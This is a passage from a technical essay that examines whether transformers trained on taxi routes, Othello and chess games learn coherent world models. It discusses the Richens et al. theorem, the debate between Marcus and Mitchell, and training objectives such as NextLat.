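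In the theorem's terms, "reach this destination eventually" is a goal of depth 1. Under the theorem's rules, an agent with no prior knowledge of the streets could achieve every such goal with zero regret by systematically trying each direction at each intersection until it arrived. The same policy would work in any city where every intersection is reachable, so it can't contain information about a particular city. Perfect success at reaching single destinations therefore doesn't imply that the agent has a map, unless efficiency also counts.

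The explorer would fail under the experiment's rules, because illegal turns end the ride and time is limited. A network that succeeds under these rules must have learned something about the streets, but the theorem doesn't guarantee how much.

Even an optimal policy for one destination could not contain the whole map. It gives one of eight directions at each of 4,580 intersections, so it contains at most 3 × 4,580 = 13,740 bits of information. A table showing where every direction leads from every intersection would take about 446,000 bits if any intersection could follow any other. Encoding that table would take optimal policies for at least 33 destinations. *How Much Information Does an Optimal Policy Contain About Its Environment?* studies this kind of question for agents that maximise a reward, and its result holds for every non-constant reward function.

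### Deterministic streets and a single failure

On the street map, the same turn at the same intersection always leads to the same place, so every transition probability P is 0 or 1. This makes the theorem's error bound zero, which means that any agent with a failure rate δ below 1 must encode every street exactly.

This conclusion follows from the proof. Suppose we offer the agent this bet on the four-intersection street: "Go to B and try East once. Either start with the action East and fail to reach C, or start with the action West and reach C." East always leads from B to C, so the second option always succeeds and the first always fails. An agent that picks the first has a failure rate of 1 on this goal. An agent with any lower failure rate must pick the second, and that choice reveals that East leads from B to C.

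Richens and colleagues confirm in their appendix that the procedure recovers such transitions exactly, but their closing explanation mistakenly says that when P is 0, the agent never bets on "at most k" successes. That bet always wins. The slip doesn't affect the result. They also state the theorem for goals of depth greater than 1, but the smallest bet in their proof has a depth of 3.

When both the agent and the world are deterministic, even a permitted failure rate of 0.9 is a strict requirement. Each attempt at a goal is certain either to succeed or to fail, so the failure rate for any achievable goal is 0 or 1. Any limit below 1 therefore requires success at every such goal. When the random-walk model always took its most probable turn, about 1% of its ordinary routes were invalid, and one invalid route is enough to violate the premise.

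However, the proof uses only the part of the stated premise about bets. In a deterministic city, one bet is enough for each combination of an intersection, a direction and a possible next intersection, which gives 4,580 × 8 × 4,580, or about 168 million, bets for Manhattan. A failed ride does not show that the network would lose any of these bets, and nobody can offer them to it because its prompt has room for only one destination. The experiments therefore show that the network fails the theorem's premise as stated, but leave open whether it would fail the part the proof uses.

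Choosing turns at random from the network's probabilities does not avoid the theorem either, because Cifuentes proved a version for randomized agents. That version requires δ below 1/2, and its error bound does not fall to zero for deterministic streets. With δ = 0.1 and m attempts per bet, the bound for these streets is about 1.54/m. Four attempts reduce it to 0.39, which is low enough to tell whether a street exists if we already know that P must be 0 or 1.

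### Exact prediction as a second necessity result

Proposition 2.3 of Vafa and colleagues suits these networks better because it concerns prediction instead of goals. A model that predicts exactly after every valid history has recovered the DFA. Perfect prediction therefore requires a world model, in the sense that the model's outputs determine the DFA's states and transitions.

We could even reconstruct the street map from an exact taxi model's outputs, without access to the network's activations. To find where East leads from B, we could take a history that leads to B, add the turn East, and test whether the model accepts the end token with each possible destination in the prompt. An exact model accepts that token only when the taxi is at its destination, so it would accept it only for C, which shows that East leads from B to C. Repeating this for every intersection and direction would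 produce the complete map.

None of the trained networks contradicts the proposition, because none predicts exactly. Even the best taxi and chess networks make mistakes, which are concentrated in sequences that ordinary test data rarely contain.

Proposition 2.3 and the 2025 theorem both depend heavily on assumptions that must hold in every case. The theorem applies even to an agent that does badly at every goal, as long as it doesn't fail completely at any of them. The proposition requires exact predictions after every history, and the Connect-4 example shows that nearly exact prediction guarantees little.

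It may not be possible for a model to learn a DFA exactly. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can be guaranteed to learn every language a DFA can describe from valid examples alone. They contrast this with a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who also co-wrote the taxi study. It shows that a learner can in principle reach soundness, which is a weaker requirement than recovering the DFA.

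### Whether the defence is empty

Defenders of the necessity claim can answer every case in the table by naming a premise of the theorems that it doesn't satisfy. One objection is that if every incoherent system counts as incompetent, and every real system fails somewhere, the theorems don't apply to any system anyone has built.

This objection is strongest in deterministic worlds. There, each bet is on whether a particular street exists, so an agent that wins every bet has answered every question about the map. Concluding that its policy contains the map then adds very little. The conclusion adds more in worlds with chance, because an agent can do poorly on every bet and still reveal accurate probabilities. But even the agents in the 20-state experiment by Richens and colleagues failed completely at some goals.

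The theorem does have consequences for imperfect agents, since it can be read in reverse. If an agent's choices encode a probability that is wrong by ε, its failure rate over goals of depth n or less must satisfy

δ ≥ 1 − 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)ε²).

Suppose a transition has probability 0.5, but the agent's choices imply a probability of 0.7. For goals of depth up to 51, the formula gives δ ≥ 1 − 0.5/(50 × 0.04) = 0.75. An error of this size therefore means that the agent achieves at least one of these goals no more than a quarter as often as the best possible agent would.

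Vafa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by experiment, arguing that incoherence makes a model fragile. Their detour test revealed this fragility without testing for a map, so defenders of the theorems can call the two shortest-path models incompetent without circular reasoning. Richens and colleagues likewise think it better to assume competence than to assume a world model, "as competence can be measured".

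The same argument works less well for the random-walk model, which handled most detours, so the objection partly succeeds. The model's low compression score can't be used to prove incompetence, because compression is what needs explaining. The theorem also guarantees only that a wrong street will make the model fail at some goal. That goal may be an odd bet that no passenger would request, so the error may never spoil a trip.

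### Good performance on average

Theorems about average performance are harder to defend, because they still apply to a system that fails once. On deterministic streets, Nayebi's bound on the recovered model's average error reduces to the average regret divided by a constant, plus a remainder that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. An agent that loses a few bets therefore still has to encode most of the transitions correctly.

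How much this guarantees depends on which bets go into the average. Nayebi's theorem gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and possible next state. In Manhattan, almost all of the 168 million combinations involve two intersections with no street between them. An agent could bet as if no action ever moves the taxi. For each of the 9,846 real streets, it would make two errors, betting that the taxi stays put and that it doesn't reach the next intersection. These 19,692 errors are about 0.012% of the total. The agent's average regret and average error would both be tiny, as the theorem requires, even though its map has no streets.

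As in the Connect-4 example, the easy questions outweigh the hard ones in the average. If the average covered only the real streets, the same agent would be wrong every time. If it weighted each street by its traffic, an agent could do well by knowing the main avenues. A low average regret therefore supports a strong conclusion only when the tasks in the average depend on the transitions that matter.

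The random-walk taxi model shows how much the choice of tasks affects measured competence. Its routes were valid on 99% of ordinary trips. In Beckmann and colleagues' stress test on random pairs of origin and destination, it reached the destination on 81%. In their hardest detour condition, it succeeded on 63%, and 25.6% of the rides included an illegal move. These are all averages for the same network with the same parameters. Before deciding whether it is a competent system with a faulty model, a critic would have to say which average measures its competence.

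### A good map and poor results

A counterexample would also have to lack an accurate world model, and the random-walk taxi model does not qualify because the internal analysis found a largely accurate map in it. Richens and colleagues allow for a similar case, in which an agent has a world model but violates the failure bound because it makes planning errors.

The taxi network's main problem, though, is tracking its position more than planning. In the theorem, the agent knows its current state, whereas the network has to infer its position from a list of turns and sometimes gets it wrong. Reinforcing the correct position in the activations brings the network closer to the theorem's setting. This made illegal moves rarer on long trips, but the network still fell short of the perfect performance that the theorem requires on deterministic streets.

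The network does not confirm the theorem either. It does not meet the theorem's premise, and tests of its internal streets did not find the exact map described in the conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues argue that researchers should stop asking whether such a network has a world model and instead examine its "world modeling", meaning its separate abilities to represent an environment, track a position in it and choose actions. They also argue that the network meets two conditions from the philosophy of representation, namely that its internal structure corresponds to the city's and that its behaviour depends on that correspondence.

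### What critics and defenders conclude

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the broadest published case that language models lack world models. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), he defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of things in the world. Ordinary software has them, such as databases or a stored chessboard, but he argues that nobody can point to anything comparable inside a language model. The only solid exception he recognises is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

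Much of his evidence comes from chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to play illegally after four moves in one game and six in another. These failures are from 2025 models and don't show how later ones play. An illegal move is also weak evidence that a model has no internal board, since a network can track the board and misapply a rule, or have a model of the game and lose track of the current position.

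Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, is more cautious. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she concludes that claims of abstract world models in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence". The first Othello study did not convince her, because its nonlinear probes might have computed the board themselves. The later linear probe results impressed her, and she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove them. But she doubts that a bag of heuristics amounts to an abstract model. She compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, the nested circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the motions of the planets, and points out that Othello-GPT's rules could not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board. She suspects that people form abstract models because their memory and energy are too limited for huge collections of rules.

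Mitchell's standard for a world model is stricter than the theorem's. Under the theorem, any policy that determines the transition probabilities contains a world model, even if the policy is stored as an enormous table. A bag of heuristics that won all the bets would therefore contain a world model according to Richens and colleagues but not according to Mitchell, so her doubts about abstraction are compatible with their proof.

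Several writers have defended the networks. Nanda thought his linear probes slightly strengthened the evidence that next-token predictors can learn a model of the world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* draws on findings about networks' internal workings to argue against the view that they resemble "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a vast table. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questioned the comparison with people in an earlier version of Marcus's argument, arguing that human world models are also messy patterns of thought that only approximate a clean formal model when they work well. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio took a middle position in Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, saying that a language model "certainly builds some representation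 of the world", though probably not the way people do.

These disputes are about what particular systems have learned, and nobody seems to have published a claim to have refuted the theorems as of early December 2026. The taxi study could not have been a response to the 2025 theorem, because it came out a year earlier. Cifuentes and Nayebi consider some of the theorem's assumptions too restrictive, but they prove further versions with those assumptions relaxed.

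Marcus comes closest to commenting on the theorem directly. In a note to his essay, he discusses a DeepMind paper that defines a world model as an approximate transition function, which matches the work of Richens and colleagues. He finds that it partly agrees with his argument, but he suspects that such functions will not be enough for human-level AI. If broad competence requires a world model and language models lack one, they can't be broadly competent, as Marcus believes. The theorem supports the first premise, but experiments are needed to test whether language models lack a world model.

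## Whether broader training produces coherent models

If these networks are incoherent only because their training did not require coherence, then more varied data or a more demanding objective should make them more coherent. Training on random data helped a great deal in the taxi and Othello experiments but not clearly in chess, and new objectives have so far brought smaller gains.

### What the training loss overlooks

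Next-token training minimises the average loss over all positions in the data, so errors in rare states hardly affect it. In the random-walk taxi data, the network's signal for the taxi's position becomes much weaker when the taxi is at least 60 moves into a trip and at least 20 from its destination, but only about one state in 1,000 meets both conditions. Suppose the network gives illegal moves a total probability of 1% in these states. Removing this error would lower the loss there by −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01, and the average loss by about 0.00001. For comparison, a choice between two equally likely turns has an unavoidable loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

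The loss also does little to train a model to distinguish states with the same legal moves, such as the two Connect-4 boards that Vafa and colleagues used as an illustration, until the game reaches a move that is legal on only one of them. A transformer can then compute the difference by attending to all the earlier moves.

A transformer may never form a belief state, which is a summary of the history that is enough to predict everything that can follow. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* cites a theorem that even perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state in the network's final activations.

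### Shortcuts to automata

A network with few layers also can't process a long sequence by updating a state once per layer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied what it can do instead. In their task, the network receives a sequence of tokens and must output the automaton's state after each one. The direct method applies the transition function once per token, taking T steps for a sequence of length T. A shortcut gives the same answers with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T.

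The four-intersection street shows how this is possible. Suppose an impossible move leaves the taxi where it is. "East" then sends A, B, C and D to B, C, D and D respectively, and two Easts send them to C, D, D and D. A network can combine neighbouring moves into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, so 100 moves take seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can track any finite automaton this way, with a number of layers proportional to log T, where T is the length of the sequence. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length. A street like this one needs only two layers, if they are wide enough, because a network can find the taxi's latest visit to either end and add up the moves since then.

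Ordinary training can find such solutions. The team trained GPT-2-style networks with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. But it also gave the networks the true state after every token, which is much more direct information than next-token prediction provides.

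The learned shortcuts failed when the data changed. One task was to say whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. A recurrent network can flip a single bit at each 1, but the transformers seem to have counted the 1s and then converted the count to odd or even. In training, each of the 100 tokens had a 50% chance of being a 1, so only about one sequence in 60,000 had more than 70 of them. Accuracy fell on sequences with unusual counts and fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Varying the position labels during training helped with longer sequences but did not solve the problem.

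A fully learned shortcut would be exact, so shallow computation does not itself cause these failures. Learning a shortcut fully is difficult because it may depend on quantities other than the state, such as the count, and training has to cover their values too. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in the same tests, as did transformers that wrote down the state after each token and gave more weight to recent tokens.

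### What examples can determine

There is also a limit on what valid examples alone can teach. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) starts from a game that E. Mark Gold analysed in 1967. An opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning a set of valid sequences, from a known list. The opponent then shows the learner only valid sequences, one by one, so that each one eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right.

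Gold proved that no method always succeeds, even if every language on the list comes from a finite automaton. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain why with an example in which the languages are sets of integers. The list contains the set of all integers and, for each k, the set of integers from −k upwards.

1. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 upwards". The learner must guess this eventually, because it may be the answer.
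2. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 upwards".
3. The opponent repeats this with −2, −3 and so on.

Every integer eventually appears, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

Producing valid examples is easier than identifying the language. In this game, a learner can always name a positive integer larger than any it has seen. That integer belongs to every set on the list, so the answer is valid even if the learner never finds out which set the opponent chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some method can eventually produce only new, valid sequences. But their algorithm loses breadth. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes it as producing invalid sequences at first and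 later generating from an increasingly small part of the language.

I think Gold's theorem, which Balogh and Jelasity cite, explains little about the networks in these cases, because it requires an infinite list of possible languages. A learner can identify any language on a finite list in the limit, and there are only finitely many automata with a given number of states and tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a network learning the map of a city with a known number of intersections. The random-walk routes pass along each Manhattan street about 450,000 times on average, so they almost certainly contain enough information to determine the map. The taxi network's remaining errors must come mainly from how it learned and used that information.

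### Random and curated data

The clearest evidence for the prediction comes from comparing networks trained on random data with networks trained on curated data, such as shortest routes or games between good players. All the networks in the table learned by predicting the next token, and higher scores are better.

| Case and measure | Curated data | Random data | Training sequences, curated and random |
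|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, compression | 0.10 (shortest), 0.05 (noisy) | 0.50 | 2.9 million and 31 million; 91 million |
| Othello, compression | 0.00 | 0.98 | 140,000; 20 million |
| Chess, games without an error against the oracle | 0.62 | 0.03 | 16 million; 10 million |
| Chess, games without an error against random moves | 0.18 | 0.05 | 500,000; 500,000 |

The first two rows fit the prediction. Random routes and games contain many histories that a sensible driver or player would never produce, so the network has to learn what is possible after them. But the random datasets also contain more sequences, and in chess, adding more random games was enough to make the networks more reliable.

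Chess is the only case with equal numbers of curated and random games, and random games didn't help there. With the larger datasets, the network trained on human games did far better than the one trained on random games. Its advantage shrank when games began with random moves, but after 60 of them the network still completed 14% of games against the oracle without an error.

These chess scores partly depend on which positions the networks reach, since the network trained on human games stays near familiar positions and often wins early. Like the learner that names only large integers, it produces valid output by keeping to a narrow part of the language. A fairer comparison would start both networks from the same positions, but Balogh and Jelasity tested the random openings only on networks trained on human games.

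Random data are not always broad, either. Random walks seldom produce a taxi that has driven a long way and is still far from its destination. Beckmann and colleagues consider data the most important influence on the taxi networks' maps, and suggest adding more of these states to the training set. This would directly test the prediction. If the network makes illegal moves in these states because it has rarely seen them, training on more of them should remove most of the errors.

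### Predicting the next hidden state

A different approach is to keep the data and change the objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* introduces a method called NextLat. Let h(t) be the transformer's final-layer activations, or hidden state, after token t. During training, a small extra network g learns to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token:

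h(t+1) ≈ g(h(t), x(t+1)).

The transformer still learns to predict tokens, but an added penalty for errors in g pushes it towards hidden states that follow a consistent rule. The extra network is in effect a transition function for the hidden states, and the transformer doesn't need it after training.

If both kinds of prediction are exact, h(t) must be a belief state. The hidden state gives the probability of each next token, g gives the hidden state after that token, and repeating the two steps gives the probability of any continuation. This does not guarantee full compression, because a hidden state that stored the entire history would also be a belief state. Two routes to the same intersection can therefore end in different hidden states.

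The researchers trained transformers on the random-walk taxi data for six passes because the results had not settled after one. The detour column gives the share of trips that were valid when a random legal turn replaced the network's choice 75% of the time. Effective rank measures roughly how many dimensions the hidden states occupy.

| Objective | Valid trips | Compression | Valid trips with detours | Effective rank |
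|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85.0% | 160.1 |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95.0% | 57.7 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95.0% | 52.7 |

NextLat has the best compression score, and its reconstructed map has few false streets, most of them local. Its detour score is no better than ordinary multi-token prediction's, so the improvement on detours doesn't require predicting hidden states.

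Beckmann and colleagues compared the next-token and NextLat networks in more detail. Both have 48 layers, the same width and six passes of training, so they differ mainly in their training objective.

| Measurement | Next token | NextLat |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Next intersection, by probing | 81.9% | 94.8% |
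| Complete set of legal moves correct | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with adversarial detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression score | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The largest gain is in information about streets, as one would expect from an objective that rewards predicting the next state. The steering test gives the opposite result, with the correct next intersection among the top five for 17.5% of streets instead of 39.7%, but Beckmann and colleagues consider steering less reliable than probing. The gains in behaviour are much smaller.

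The error and recovery rates may explain why. In the stress test, the NextLat network put the taxi at the wrong intersection at 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the next-token network. But it recovered within five moves from only 77.4% of these errors, compared with 91.2% for the next-token network. Both networks therefore made about five errors per 10,000 steps that they did not correct within five moves. NextLat seems to have prevented mainly errors that the next-token network would have corrected anyway.

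NextLat helped more on tasks that require planning. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% with next-token training to 58.7% with NextLat. Predicting eight extra tokens did almost as well, at 57.3%. For a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and next-token predictions became slightly worse. There is little sign so far that the method makes models of ordinary text much more coherent.

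### When a harder objective teaches false transitions

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead makes it represent histories with the same future more similarly. This helps compression, but in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show that it can also teach the model transitions that don't exist. They trained a very small linear model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model learned to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a step from A to D, which appears on neither path. Since D leads to E, going from A to D would still give the correct prediction of E two steps after A.

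As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues add two penalties. One keeps each predicted future state close to the hidden state the network actually reaches at that step, and the other keeps it close to the network's representation of the correct token. On small graphs modelled on street networks, they measured how similar the hidden states were for histories with the same destination and the same next position. The similarity averaged 0.22 with next-token training, 0.32 with four-token prediction and 0.38 with the two penalties. But it also rose, from 0.10 with next-token training to 0.17, for histories with the same next position and different destinations, which are different states. They also report fewer illegal shortcuts and better resistance to disturbances, including on the Manhattan taxi data.

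In chess, the more demanding objective was to predict every legal move instead of the one played. For networks trained on 10 million random games, this objective lengthened the average game against the oracle from about 51 to 81 moves after the opening, but the oracle still succeeded 99.2% of the time. On human games, it raised the share of checkmates and stalemates that the network recognised at exactly the right moment from 31% to 61%. The method needs someone who knows the rules to list the legal moves, so it could not reveal the rules of an unfamiliar domain.

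Giving a model less information can also make its task harder. The orbit networks learned precise representations of forces only when researchers limited their input to two past positions, so that they could not rely on fitting a long curve. Coherence seems to depend on whether training removes the easy alternatives to tracking the state, and greater variety is only one way to do that.

### How close the networks come to full coherence

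None of these changes has produced a fully coherent network for Manhattan, Othello or chess. The Othello network trained on random games comes closest, with a compression score of 0.98, although that test mostly covered opening positions. The best Manhattan score is NextLat's 0.71, which dropped to 0.556 when Beckmann and colleagues ran the original version of the test.

Models do get perfect scores on much smaller problems. On the odd-or-even task, Liu and colleagues found no errors by their LSTMs, or by their transformers that wrote down each state, at any length or mix of tokens they tested. Such tests can't rule out an error on an untried sequence, but analyzing the whole algorithm can, as Quirke and colleagues did for their small addition transformer. Next-token training can therefore sometimes produce an exact procedure.
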